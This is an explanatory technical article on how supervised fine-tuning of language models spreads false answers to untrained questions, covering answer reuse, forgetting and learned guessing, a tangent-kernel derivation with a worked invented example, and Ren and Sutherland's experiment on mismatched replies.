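# How supervised fine-tuning on one question spreads fabricated answers to other questions

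## What fine-tuning changes, and three ways false answers can spread

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the further training of a pretrained language model on pairs of prompts and target answers. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Training a model to give one answer also shifts its answers to questions that are not in the training data, and some of the shifted answers are false. A false answer that a model gives as if it were true is called a hallucination. Fine-tuning is only one source of hallucinations. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also traces them to errors and gaps in the pre-training text and to randomness in how a model picks its words.

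### Logits, probabilities and the loss

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, so that it predicts the next token well across a very large amount of text. The resulting base model has learned many facts, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions. Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a base model given a question may answer it, add more questions, or remark that the question is important, because all of these follow questions in ordinary writing.

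The probabilities start out as raw scores. For a prompt $x$, the network computes one score $z_v$, called a logit, for each token $v$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

In a simplified example, a model answers an invented question, "Who composed the opera *The Glass Orchard*?", and only three answers are possible, each a single token. Logits of 2 for Verdi, 1 for Puccini and −1 for Lindqvist give probabilities of 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%.

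SFT minimises the negative log-likelihood of the target answer. If the training data give Lindqvist as the composer, the loss on this example is −ln 0.035, or about 3.35. Raise the Lindqvist logit to 3 and leave the other two alone, and the probability of Lindqvist climbs to 66.5% while the loss falls to 0.41. Verdi meanwhile drops from 70.5% to 24.5%, although its own logit has not moved. An answer can lose its place simply because a competitor gained. For a target $y$ of several tokens, the loss adds up the same quantity token by token, each time conditioning on the part of the answer that came before:

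$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This formula does not depend on whether the target is true or whether the model could have produced it unaided. It also has no term for any other question, so it does nothing to keep the model's other answers from changing.

Fine-tuning a model on one question can change its answers to others, because the same weights produce every answer. Training lowers the loss through gradient steps, which are small changes to the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Each step changes weights that the model also uses to answer questions about bridges and chemistry. Fine-tuning depends on this sharing, since without it a few thousand examples could not teach a model to answer the millions of questions outside them. How far a step on one prompt moves the output on another depends on the pair. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the change,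 to first order, as a product involving a kernel, which measures how strongly the two prompts are coupled through the weights, and a residual, which is the gap between the target and the current prediction.

### Answers the model did not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) define what a model "knows" by its behaviour. A fact is known if the model can produce the right answer when prompted, and unknown if it never does. Their base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind. When asked where Benedict is located, it answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington or Texas, but never the reference answer, Hubbard County. A model gets some facts right only sometimes, so Gekhman and colleagues use a graded test.

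Fine-tuning data contain answers that the model did not learn in pre-training, because the people who write the data cannot see what it did learn. An annotator who answers a question about a minor composer may supply a fact that the pre-training text mentioned once or not at all. Using another model to write the answers does not help, since a larger model will have learned facts that the smaller one did not.

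Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, measured how much of the factual content in OpenAssistant the base model Qwen3-4B-Base already knew. OpenAssistant is a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and it was not assembled to teach new facts. The researchers split each answer into separate claims and excluded those that needed no stored knowledge. For each remaining claim, they asked the model five questions and sampled two replies to each. A claim counted as known if at least two questions drew a matching reply and no more than two drew a contradiction. By this standard, the model knew 79.4% of the claims and did not know about a fifth. A stricter or looser threshold would change the figure, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no label oversimplifies knowledge, which is a matter of degree.

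### Answer reuse, factual forgetting and learned guessing

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on the *Glass Orchard* question with the answer "Marta Lindqvist", which is correct in this invented world but which the model did not know. This could cause three kinds of damage, all of which researchers often call hallucination.

When asked who wrote the novel *The Glass Harbour*, the fine-tuned model replies "Marta Lindqvist", an answer it was trained to give to a different question. This error is called answer reuse. Ren and Sutherland propose in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that fine-tuning strengthens such errors, where a model uses phrases or facts from the response to question B to answer question A. Ren's later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), presents the idea as a hypothetical explanation for one type of hallucination and leaves other types to be explained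 by other mechanisms.

Something similar happens in ordinary instruction tuning, which is SFT on a broad mixture of requests. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024), four experts marked false or unhelpful phrases in models' responses. A string search found about 72% of the marked phrases in the fine-tuning data. In one case, a model answering a question about the longest and shortest words in English used material from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. A string match alone is weak evidence because common phrases appear in many texts, so the experts also read the candidate source examples. When fine-tuning had updated all the weights, they linked 87% of 1,000 randomly chosen hallucinated phrases to training examples about related concepts. For LoRA, which trains only a small addition to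 the weights, the share was 13.9%. These links rest on human judgement, but common phrases alone would not easily explain the gap between the two methods.

In factual forgetting, the wrong answer need not come from the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, the model answered "Who composed *Carmen*?" with Georges Bizet; afterwards it says Jules Massenet, who appears nowhere in that data. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, define hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before. The word "forgetting" is slightly too strong, since the fact may still be stored in the weights even though the model can no longer retrieve it. Kaplan and colleagues leave this possibility open.

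In learned guessing, the model never had the fact. Suppose it is asked who composed *The Salt Road*, an opera absent from all its training data. Before fine-tuning, it answered "I don't know". Now it answers "Henrik Aldous", a plausible name that occurs in no training example, because the habit of supplying a name has spread to this question. According to *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), a model's false answers tend to mirror the responses attached to the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. This implies that giving those examples other responses, such as "I don't know", would teach a different habit. Most benchmarks also encourage guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) compares models to students sitting an exam that awards a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank. Under this scoring, a model that always guesses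 gets a higher score than one that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

The categories can overlap. A model that credited *Carmen* to Marta Lindqvist would be both reusing an answer and forgetting the correct one. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) shows that training on little-known facts can lead a model to ignore the name in the question and give a generic, plausible answer, even when its weights encode the right one. A before-and-after test would record this as forgetting, though it looks like guessing. The categories are still worth separating because each has to be measured differently. To detect reuse, an experimenter tracks the probability of one particular answer on the wrong question. Forgetting shows up only on questions the model used to get right, and guessing only on questions it could never answer.

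### The conjecture that training teaches fabrication

Leo Gao argued in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, that imitation can teach a model to guess. His post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* considers a model trained to maximise the likelihood of a human expert's demonstrations. When the expert knows something that the model does not, the model can match the demonstration only by guessing the missing information and then acting as confidently as the expert.

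John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the argument in a public lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023, now an episode of the university's podcast, Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The Decoder summarises his reasoning, which treats the facts in the base model as a graph and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off it. If the graph already links *Star Wars* to science fiction, training on that answer teaches the model to look up the fact and report it. If the graph holds nothing about a spin-off film on Han Solo, training on the answer "Solo" teaches the model to answer without looking anything up, even though the answer is true. Schulman expected the same problem in Alpaca, a smaller model fine-tuned on the output of a larger one.

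Goldberg, writing the same month and crediting the talk, describes two possible outcomes when the model doesn't know the answer. The model may memorise the one question and its answer, which Goldberg calls "not harmful, but also not very effective". Or it may generalise and learn to make things up. The conjecture is about the second outcome, but Goldberg's view of the first seems too optimistic. A model that memorises an answer must still change weights that it uses for everything else, and reuse and forgetting are two ways this could do harm without the model learning any habit.

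Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two objections in the comments. The first was that Schulman's picture assumes fine-tuning leaves the graph unchanged, whereas training all the weights could add the new fact to it. The second was that the supervised models in OpenAI's own InstructGPT paper hallucinated less than the base models. This is a fair challenge to the view that SFT makes models less truthful overall, but it does not settle whether training on unknown answers does so. Fine-tuning could reduce false answers overall even if the unknown examples in it increased them. Testing this requires varying the share of unknown answers while keeping the rest of the training the same.

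Becker and colleagues did this with the OpenAssistant data. They built three training sets with the same prompts, the same 302 refusals and the same 1,777 answers to rewrite. In the rewritten answers, they kept only known claims for the first set, equal numbers of known and unknown claims for the second, and only unknown claims for the third. They then asked each model for short biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 51.8% of the first model's claims, 39.5% of the second's and 39.1% of the third's. Training on unknown claims therefore lowered the share of supported claims, but going from half to all unknown made almost no further difference. The first model also declined 214 of the 500 requests, compared with 13 and 4 for the others, so some of its advantage must come from declining to write about obscure people. These results fit learned guessing well, but they come from one base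 model and one dataset, and the answers in the third set also contained fewer claims on average.

Schulman and Goldberg both looked to reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers, to correct the habit. But *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that later training aimed at reasoning raised models' recall of their own reinforced false answers by 4.83% on average and made them less likely to abstain from giving those answers afterwards.

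In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues described the link between new facts and hallucination as a common conjecture. The experiments that set out to test or explain it measured three different things. Gekhman's group and Kaplan's tracked errors on facts the model had known, Ren and Sutherland studied how a trained answer carries over to the wrong question, and *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* looked at replies to unfamiliar queries. A clear result on forgetting known facts is therefore, by itself, weak evidence about how models guess when a query is unfamiliar.

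The evidence is mixed on whether similarity between prompts can show, before training, which ones fine-tuning will affect. Ghosh and colleagues compared test instructions with the training examples that their experts had identified as sources of borrowed phrases. The average similarity in meaning was only 0.418, and comparing meaning or wording alone often failed to locate the source. Kaplan and colleagues, however, argue that the order in which stored facts are damaged can be predicted before training from the overlap between the model's internal representations of the old and new subjects. They claim to predict only that order, not the amount of damage. The two findings need not conflict, since two questions that look unrelated to a reader may still have similar internal representations.

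## How a training step on one question changes the answer to another

A single training step on the *Glass Orchard* question also changes the model's answer to "Who composed *Aida*?", which is not in the training data. Ren and Sutherland analyse such side effects one step at a time in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, and Ren gives the full derivation in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. Their formula multiplies the kernel and the residual by a third factor, normalisation. The derivation needs only the chain rule of calculus and the assumption that the step is small.

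### Deriving the change

Let $x_u$ be the trained prompt, $y_u$ its target answer, and $x_o$ another prompt that the experimenter only observes. For now, every answer is a single token from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. If the vector $\theta$ holds all the weights, plain gradient descent moves them by

$$\theta' - \theta = -\eta\, \nabla_\theta L(x_u, y_u)^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. When the weights move only slightly, the log-probabilities for the observed prompt change almost in proportion:

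$$\Delta \log p(x_o) \approx \nabla_\theta \log p(x_o)\,(\theta' - \theta)$$

The left-hand side is a list of $V$ numbers, one for each possible answer to the observed question.

The weights affect the probabilities and the loss only through the logits $z$. The chain rule therefore splits each gradient into a part about the logits and a part about the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p(x_o) = \nabla_z \log p(x_o)\,\nabla_\theta z(x_o), \qquad \nabla_\theta L(x_u, y_u) = \nabla_z L(x_u, y_u)\,\nabla_\theta z(x_u)$$

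Substituting these into the line above and grouping the two weight gradients gives

$$\Delta \log p(x_o) = -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u) + O(\eta^2)$$

with

$$\mathcal{A}(x_o) = I - \mathbf{1}\,p(x_o)^\top, \qquad \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u) = \nabla_\theta z(x_o)\,\nabla_\theta z(x_u)^\top, \qquad \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u) = p(x_u) - e_{y_u}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and $e_{y_u}$ is a column with a 1 for the target token and 0 elsewhere. The last term, $O(\eta^2)$, is the error of the linear approximation. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives its scale as $\eta^2$ times the squared norm of the trained prompt's logit gradient. Halving the step size therefore halves the main effect and cuts the error to about a quarter.

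### Residual, kernel and normalisation

The formula is easiest to read from right to left, starting with the residual $\mathcal{G}$, which is computed on the trained question alone. It is the model's current prediction minus the target, and the minus sign in front of the formula turns it into a push towards the target. The push on the target's logit is 0.99 if the model gives the target a probability of 1%, and 0.05 if it gives the target 95%. Every other token's logit gets a downward push equal to that token's current probability, so the most probable wrong token gets the largest downward push.

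The residual measures how improbable the target is under the model, so it can be large even when the model can state the fact correctly. For example, a model that can name an opera's composer may assign most of its probability to replies that begin with "The composer was". A target that begins with the bare name then has a large residual on its first token.

The kernel $\mathcal{K}$ determines how a push on the trained prompt's logits moves the logits on the other question. It is a $V \times V$ table of inner products between gradients. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how far token $i$'s logit on the observed prompt moves per unit of push on token $j$'s logit on the trained prompt. An entry is large when the same weights strongly affect both logits, and zero when their gradients are perpendicular. The inner products include only the weights that training may change, so LoRA and full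 fine-tuning have different kernels even when they start from the same model. $\mathcal{K}$ is called the empirical neural tangent kernel. "Tangent" refers to the straight-line approximation, and "empirical" means that the kernel is computed for one actual network, not for an idealised one of infinite width.

In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren demonstrates the coupling on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ren trained a network for one step on a picture of a 4, with a large learning rate to make the effect visible. In a small-scale version of answer reuse, the probability of the label "4" then rose for a picture of a 9, which looks somewhat like a 4. It barely changed for a picture of a 0.

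The product $-\eta\,\mathcal{K}\mathcal{G}$ is the change in the observed question's logits. The normalisation factor $\mathcal{A}$ converts it into a change in log-probabilities by subtracting the average logit change, weighted by each token's current probability. A token gains probability only if its logit change is greater than this average. If every logit rose by the same amount, no probability would change.

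The kernel between two questions has the same overall size whichever one is trained on, but the effect on the other question's answer differs, because the residual comes from the trained question and the normalisation from the observed one. Training on an obscure opera can therefore change the answer about *Aida* more than training on *Aida* changes the answer about the obscure opera.

### A worked example

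Suppose that a model's last layer is linear and that training changes nothing else. Each prompt enters this layer as a feature vector $\phi$, a list of numbers that encodes the prompt, and the logits are $z = W\phi$. In this case, the kernel reduces to a single number times the identity matrix:

$$\mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u) = (\phi_o \cdot \phi_u)\,I$$

If the feature vectors have length 1, that number is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose it is 0.5, the step size is 1, and the only possible answers are Lindqvist, Verdi and Puccini. Before the training step, the model gives these answers probabilities of 0.01, 0.60 and 0.39, in that order, on the *Glass Orchard* question, where the training target is Lindqvist. On the *Aida* question, it gives them 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09, so it correctly favours Verdi.

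The push on the trained question is (0.99, −0.60, −0.39). Half of it carries over to the other question, so the logits there change by 0.495, −0.300 and −0.195. Applying the softmax to the new logits shows that Lindqvist's probability rises from 1.0% to about 2.2%. The first-order formula predicts a rise of 0.778 in Lindqvist's log-probability, which is close to the exact rise of 0.773 even though the step is large.

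Verdi's probability drops from 90.0% to 88.1% on a question where Verdi is the right answer. This is partly because Verdi was the model's main wrong guess on the *Glass Orchard* question, so the training step lowered Verdi's logit there, and half of that decrease carried over. Puccini's probability rises from 9.0% to 9.8% even though its logit also fell, because Verdi's fell further. Training on one answer can thus weaken a correct answer to another question and strengthen a wrong one that was never a target, and factual forgetting could begin this way.

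Now suppose that the model had already learned about Lindqvist and gave the three answers probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 on the trained question. The same step moves the logits on *Aida* by only 0.025, −0.015 and −0.010, and the probability of Lindqvist there rises from 1.0% to about 1.04%. The two questions are as similar as before, so the spillover is smaller only because the model already gave the training answer a high probability.

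In this simplified model, if the cosine is 0, nothing carries over, however surprising the target. In a real network, training usually changes weights in many layers, and each layer adds its own inner products to the kernel. Training on one prompt can therefore still change the answer to another through earlier layers, even if their last-layer features are perpendicular.

Repeating the step on the *Glass Orchard* question gives the following percentages for Lindqvist:

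| Steps taken | Trained question, target unknown at first | *Aida*, cosine 0.5 | *Aida*, cosine 0 | *Aida*, cosine 0.5, target at 95% from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 16.1 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 40.3 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 74.4 | 15.5 | 1.0 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 25.4 | 1.0 | 1.35 |

The push weakens as the model learns the target, from 0.99 at the start to about 0.09 after ten steps, so most of the damage comes early. Nothing in this example restores the *Aida* answer. If *Aida* were also in the training data, its own residual would grow as the probability of Verdi fell, and training on it would raise that probability again. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* writes the change over a full pass through the data as a sum of such effects, with one term for the example itself and one for each other training example.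 A held-out known fact has no term of its own, although related training examples may support it.

Ren shows how these terms compete in a simulation with three overlapping classes of points. A few points had labels that differed from those of the points around them. The network's prediction for such a point first moved towards the class of its neighbours and later towards its assigned label. The neighbours' combined effect was stronger at first, but their residuals shrank as the network fitted them, and the point's own residual then had the larger effect. A target that contradicts what similar examples suggest therefore keeps a large residual for longer than most, and continues to change the network after the easy examples have little effect.

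### Why a shift need not change the answer

After ten steps, Lindqvist has 25.4% on the *Aida* question, but Verdi still leads with 66.4%, so a model that always gives its most probable answer would still be right. The margin, which is Verdi's logit minus Lindqvist's, started at ln(0.90/0.01), or about 4.5. The first step reduced it by 0.795, and each later step reduced it by less than the one before. In this example, Lindqvist overtakes Verdi only after about 50 steps, when the model gives Lindqvist roughly 98.5% on the trained question.

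Suppose a third question also has a cosine of 0.5 to the trained one, but starts with Lindqvist at 30%, Verdi at 45% and Puccini at 25%. The kernel, residual and logit changes are the same as for *Aida*, but the margin is only 0.41, so the first step puts Lindqvist ahead, with 47.7% against Verdi's 32.3%. The formula gives the direction and size of the logit changes, but whether the top answer flips also depends on the observed question's margin, which is not part of the kernel or the residual. Kaplan and colleagues, who use a version of the formula for an associative memory, include a margin in their law of forgetting for this reason.

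Many systems pick answers at random according to their probabilities instead of always giving the most probable one, so even a small shift matters somewhat. After one step, such a model would credit *Aida* to Lindqvist about once in 46 replies instead of once in 100. An experiment that records only the top answer would miss this, while one that records only probabilities can show large changes that never produce a wrong reply. Ren similarly notes that the method is limited because a change in a model's confidence in certain replies is not the same as a change in what the model can do.

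### Answers of more than one token

Two standard features of training keep the formula manageable for longer answers, where each token depends on the ones before it. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of the answer given the correct earlier tokens from the dataset, not tokens it generated itself. A causal mask hides all later tokens. An answer of $L$ tokens therefore amounts to $L$ separate single-token predictions, which the network computes in one pass.

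Each trained token then has its own residual, and the changes add up. For the token at position $m$ of an observed answer $y_o$,

$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x_o, y_{o,<m}) = -\eta \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathcal{A}_m\,\mathcal{K}_{m,l}\,\mathcal{G}_l + O(\eta^2)$$

where $\mathcal{K}_{m,l}$ couples position $m$ of the observed answer to position $l$ of the trained one. In a long training answer, tokens that the model already predicts well add little to the sum. Most of the push comes from the tokens that surprise it, such as an unfamiliar name. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* avoids the sum by following only the first token of the reply, where the simpler formula applies directly.

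The kernel now depends on the answers as well as the prompts, because each prediction follows a prompt and part of an answer. An experimenter can check whether "Marta Lindqvist" has become a more likely answer to the question about *The Glass Harbour* by giving the model that question followed by the name and adding up the changes in log-probability for the name's tokens. The log-probability of the surname may well rise more than that of the first name, because once "Marta" is in place, the text so far ends the same way as in the training example, which probably makes the coupling stronger.

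In this test the experimenter supplies the answer, whereas a model in use continues from the words it has already generated. A higher probability for "Lindqvist" after "Marta" therefore has an effect only if the model produces "Marta", but once it does, even by a small chance, the rest of the trained answer may follow. The formula gives the change in probability of any particular reply, but predicting which reply a model will produce requires following its choices token by token.

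### How far the formula holds over a whole training run

For a single small step of plain gradient descent, the formula follows from calculus and holds for any network whose outputs vary smoothly with its weights. But fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and each one changes the weights used to compute the next kernel. The residual also changes, but predictably, because it shrinks as the model learns. Changes in the kernel are harder to predict. If the kernel changed freely, we could learn little about the later steps from similarity measured before training.

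Ren assumes only that the kernel roughly preserves the ranking of a trained example's influence on other examples, so the examples it affects most early in training are still the ones it affects most later. This is weaker than the classical assumption, called lazy training, that the kernel hardly changes at all. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren supports the weaker assumption with plots of the kernel's size over about 1,000 passes through the MNIST digits. Ren calls the first 30 or so passes "messy". After that, the size still changed a great deal, but the ranking between digits stayed relatively stable, with 4 and 9 strongly coupled throughout, as were 5 and 8.

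This network classified only ten digits, far fewer than the tokens in a language model's vocabulary, and it started from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from a trained model. Ren argues that the final 200 passes resemble fine-tuning. In *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023), Ren and three co-authors tracked the kernel on 2,500 pairs of inputs and found that it changed more slowly in a pretrained network than in one that started from random weights. But their tasks involved images and molecules. For language models, Ren writes in the thesis that fine-tuning "often operates" in a regime where the kernel is relatively stable, and concedes that the analysis becomes less certain where it is not.

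The most direct measurement on large language models comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA to judge the sentiment of financial text, and compared the kernel during training with the kernel at the start. They treated each kernel as a list of numbers and took the cosine between the two lists. The kernel changed, but the cosine stayed above 0.99. They also proved that if the cosine stays close to 1, training behaves as though the kernel were fixed, apart from a change in speed and a bounded error.

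A cosine of 0.99 is encouraging, but at that value their bound still allows an error of about 14% of the strongest push the initial kernel could deliver. The largest entries also dominate this kind of cosine, so the small entries that couple apparently unrelated questions could change considerably without lowering it much. Those small entries are the ones that matter when an answer turns up on an unexpected question.

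Other results on language models are less uniform. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) reports that, across 14 language-understanding tasks, fine-tuning often behaved as a fixed kernel would predict when the input included a meaningful prompt, but not for every combination of task and prompt. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compares SFT with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and includes kernel measurements on 256 samples with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It concludes that reinforcement learning stays close to lazy training, while SFT changes the model's internal features more. The change under SFT may still be small, but this result is a reason not to assume that the kernel is stable in SFT.

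Theory does not fill the gap either. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) prove that the kernel of a pretrained network with attention layers, which let tokens exchange information, stays nearly constant during fine-tuning. The change shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the network's width. Their proof covers regression with plain gradient descent and a very small learning rate, and it requires sufficiently wide layers. It also assumes that the pretrained weights are close to the random values from which pre-training began, which is hard to believe of a model trained on a large part of the internet.

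The choice of optimiser also matters. Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients, so the inner products in the kernel no longer describe the step exactly. Rescaling also weakens the link between a small residual and a small step. If every gradient shrank by the same factor, Adam would soon take steps of nearly the same size as before. In a mixed batch, the contrast between known and unknown answers partly remains, because the surprising examples still contribute most to the shared gradient. The theoretical results in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* cover Adam, but only in the early stage of training.

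### Measuring the coupling in practice

Even a perfectly stable kernel would be too large to compute in full. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the table for a single pair of positions has ten billion entries, so researchers reduce it to a single number, usually its overall size. Ren does this in most of the analysis and lists it as a limitation, since the full table can change the direction of a push as well as its strength. In a real network, a push towards Lindqvist on one question might also raise the logit of a different Swedish surname on the other, which could not happen in the worked example. A single number cannot show which answer gains.

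Wang and colleagues use a shortcut that takes less computation. They add up all the logits for each prompt, compute one gradient of the sum, and take the inner product of the two prompts' gradients. The shortcut works because the gradients of different logits were nearly perpendicular, with similarities below 0.02 in their sample. They used the resulting scores, computed near the start of training, to choose 9,000 general examples to add to 1,000 examples from a specialised field such as medicine or law. Training on the combined set improved Llama3-8B-Instruct by 8.7 points on average, compared with 0.8 points for the specialised examples alone. Much of that gap could come from having ten times as much data, but their selection also did better than random selection and existing selection methods. An early measurement of the kernel can therefore indicate which examples will help a given task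 on average. Forecasting formulas built on the kernel attempt the harder task of predicting which individual answers will go wrong.

The coupling between two questions need not match how similar they seem to a reader. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues tested this with linear and simple non-linear models. The overlap between gradients closely tracked how much fine-tuning on a few examples changed the outputs for other inputs, but the distance between inputs did not predict it. They also proved a lower limit on the average squared change across other inputs. This limit grows with the square of the gradient overlap and the square of the initial residual, the same two quantities used in the worked example.

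A common precaution is to keep the weights close to their starting values, for instance by stopping early or penalising movement. Awasthi and colleagues show that this alone does not prevent spillover, because fitting even a few new answers requires moving the weights, and the direction of that movement matters as well as its length. Their theorem assumes squared error, not the log-likelihood loss of SFT. Its guarantee also weakens as the number of training examples grows, so it is much weaker for a fine-tuning run with thousands of examples than for an edit with a handful.

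## An experiment that paired each question with another question's answer

The one-step formula implies that training a model on one question can make that question's answer more probable after a different question. Ren and Sutherland tested for this effect in real language models in a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. During SFT, they repeatedly measured the probability a model assigned to one training question's answer as a reply to another training question. That probability kept rising, although no training example paired the two. They suggest this could explain answer reuse, but while the result is good evidence of spillover, it is much weaker evidence of hallucination.

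### Fourteen replies to each prompt

The training data came from two collections that developers use to teach chat models which replies people prefer. Anthropic-HH contains conversations with an assistant, and UltraFeedback covers a broad range of instructions. Each example has a prompt, a preferred reply and a less preferred one. Ren and Sutherland drew 5,000 examples at random from a collection and fine-tuned models on the prompts and preferred replies. They used four Pythia models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion parameters.

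They then picked 500 of the training prompts for closer study. A prompt has too many possible replies to track them all, so they scored fourteen kinds chosen to represent the range. These include the preferred reply, the less preferred reply, the model's own reply before fine-tuning, and several rephrasings by GPT-4 or by the model itself. One prompt, for example, is a conversation about getting rid of cigarette odour, and its preferred reply asks the user to say more about the smell.

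Some of the fourteen responses have nothing to do with the prompt. One, the mismatched answer, is the preferred reply to a different training prompt. In the cigarette example, it is a remark about upcoming game releases. Another is the preferred reply to a test-set prompt, which the model never trains on; here it is about a search for recipes. The list also includes a random English sentence about a dancing purple cat and two strings of shuffled words.

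After every 25 updates (100 training examples), the researchers gave the model each prompt followed by each prewritten reply and added up the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens. They then averaged these totals over the 500 prompts for each kind of reply.

### How the probabilities moved

| Reply scored after a training prompt | Did the model train on this reply? | Log-probability during SFT |
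|---|---|---|
| The prompt's own preferred reply | Yes | Rises throughout |
| GPT-4 rephrasings of the preferred reply | No | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The less preferred reply | No | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Preferred reply to a test-set prompt | No | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Random English sentence | No | Rises slightly, then falls, turning earlier than the test-set reply |
| Shuffled words | No | Falls throughout |
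| Preferred reply to another training prompt | Yes, but after a different prompt | Rises throughout, more slowly than the prompt's own reply |

The average log-probability of the prompts' own preferred replies rose from about −130 to about −90 within eight passes through the data. Ren and Sutherland plot the other changes without stating their size, but the plots' scales give rough limits. On Anthropic-HH, the log-probability of the test-set reply rose and fell within a range of about 10 units over the first three passes, and that of the random sentence within about 4. The mismatched answer gained a few tens of units at most. The same trends appeared on both collections and in all five models compared, although the Pythia and Qwen curves differed slightly.

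The rise of the mismatched answer is more surprising when compared with the rephrasings. Late in training, a good paraphrase of the correct answer was becoming less likely, while an irrelevant answer worded exactly as in the training data was still becoming more likely. Training on an answer's exact words evidently affected its probability more than its meaning did.

Ren and Sutherland also suspect that SFT favours format over meaning. They asked GPT-4 for rephrasings that kept the meaning but changed the wording, and others that kept the format but changed the meaning. The models usually gave a higher probability to the rephrasings that kept the format. This is only weak evidence, because GPT-4 did not always follow the instruction. In the cigarette example, the rephrasing that should have changed the meaning still contains a request to the user for details about the odour.

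### Two upward forces and the test-set control

Ren and Sutherland attribute the steady rise in the mismatched answer's probability to two effects. Training on the prompt with its own reply also raises the probability of similar replies to that prompt. The model also trains on the mismatched answer with its own prompt, and some of the resulting increase in probability carries over to the prompt it was mismatched with. They suggest that the second effect may be stronger. Only the first effect raises the probability of the test-set reply, and it weakens as the model learns the prompt's own reply and the residual shrinks. The test-set reply's probability then starts to fall.

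The comparison is easier to see if the change over one pass through the data is split by training example. Let $x_u$ be the prompt, $y_j$ the mismatched answer and $y_{\text{test}}$ the test-set reply. Then

$$\Delta \log p(y_j \mid x_u) \approx F_u + F_j + F_{\text{rest}}$$

$$\Delta \log p(y_{\text{test}} \mid x_u) \approx F'_u + F'_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $F_u$ is the effect of training on $x_u$ with its own reply, $F_j$ is the effect of training on $y_j$ after its own prompt, and $F_{\text{rest}}$ is the combined effect of the other 4,998 examples. The primes mark the same effects on the test-set reply. Both replies come from the same collection, so these shared effects should be about equal on average. The gap between the two curves therefore estimates $F_j$, the part that comes from training on the mismatched answer.

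This control addresses the objection that all the preferred replies share a style. A model that learns to sound like a helpful assistant will assign a higher probability to any reply in that style, whatever the question. Shared style probably accounts for much of the early rise, and most of that effect must come from the 4,998 other examples, which the two-force account leaves out. But style alone cannot explain why the curves later separated, because the test-set replies have the same style and their probability fell while that of the mismatched answers kept rising.

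Another check supports the idea that training on a reply also makes similar replies more likely. When the researchers trained a Pythia model on the less preferred replies instead, the pattern reversed. Rephrasings of the less preferred replies now fell less in probability than the model's original reply, while rephrasings of the preferred replies fell as fast as the original. Because only the training target had changed, this reversal is more direct evidence than the shape of any single curve.

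In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren adds that the random sentence usually began to lose probability before the test-set reply did. Ren argues that the test-set reply, because it also answers a question, resembles the trained replies more closely and so gets more upward push. This is reasonable, but Ren judged the similarity by intuition rather than by a kernel value.

Ren and Sutherland's explanation of why the shuffled text's probability falls is less convincing. They expect the kernel between the shuffled text and the trained replies to be very small, so that almost nothing pushes this probability up. They say it falls because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one. But in their formula the kernel multiplies downward pushes as well as upward ones. If it were close to zero, the shuffled text's probability should hardly change, like that of the *Aida* answer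 at a cosine of 0 in the worked example.

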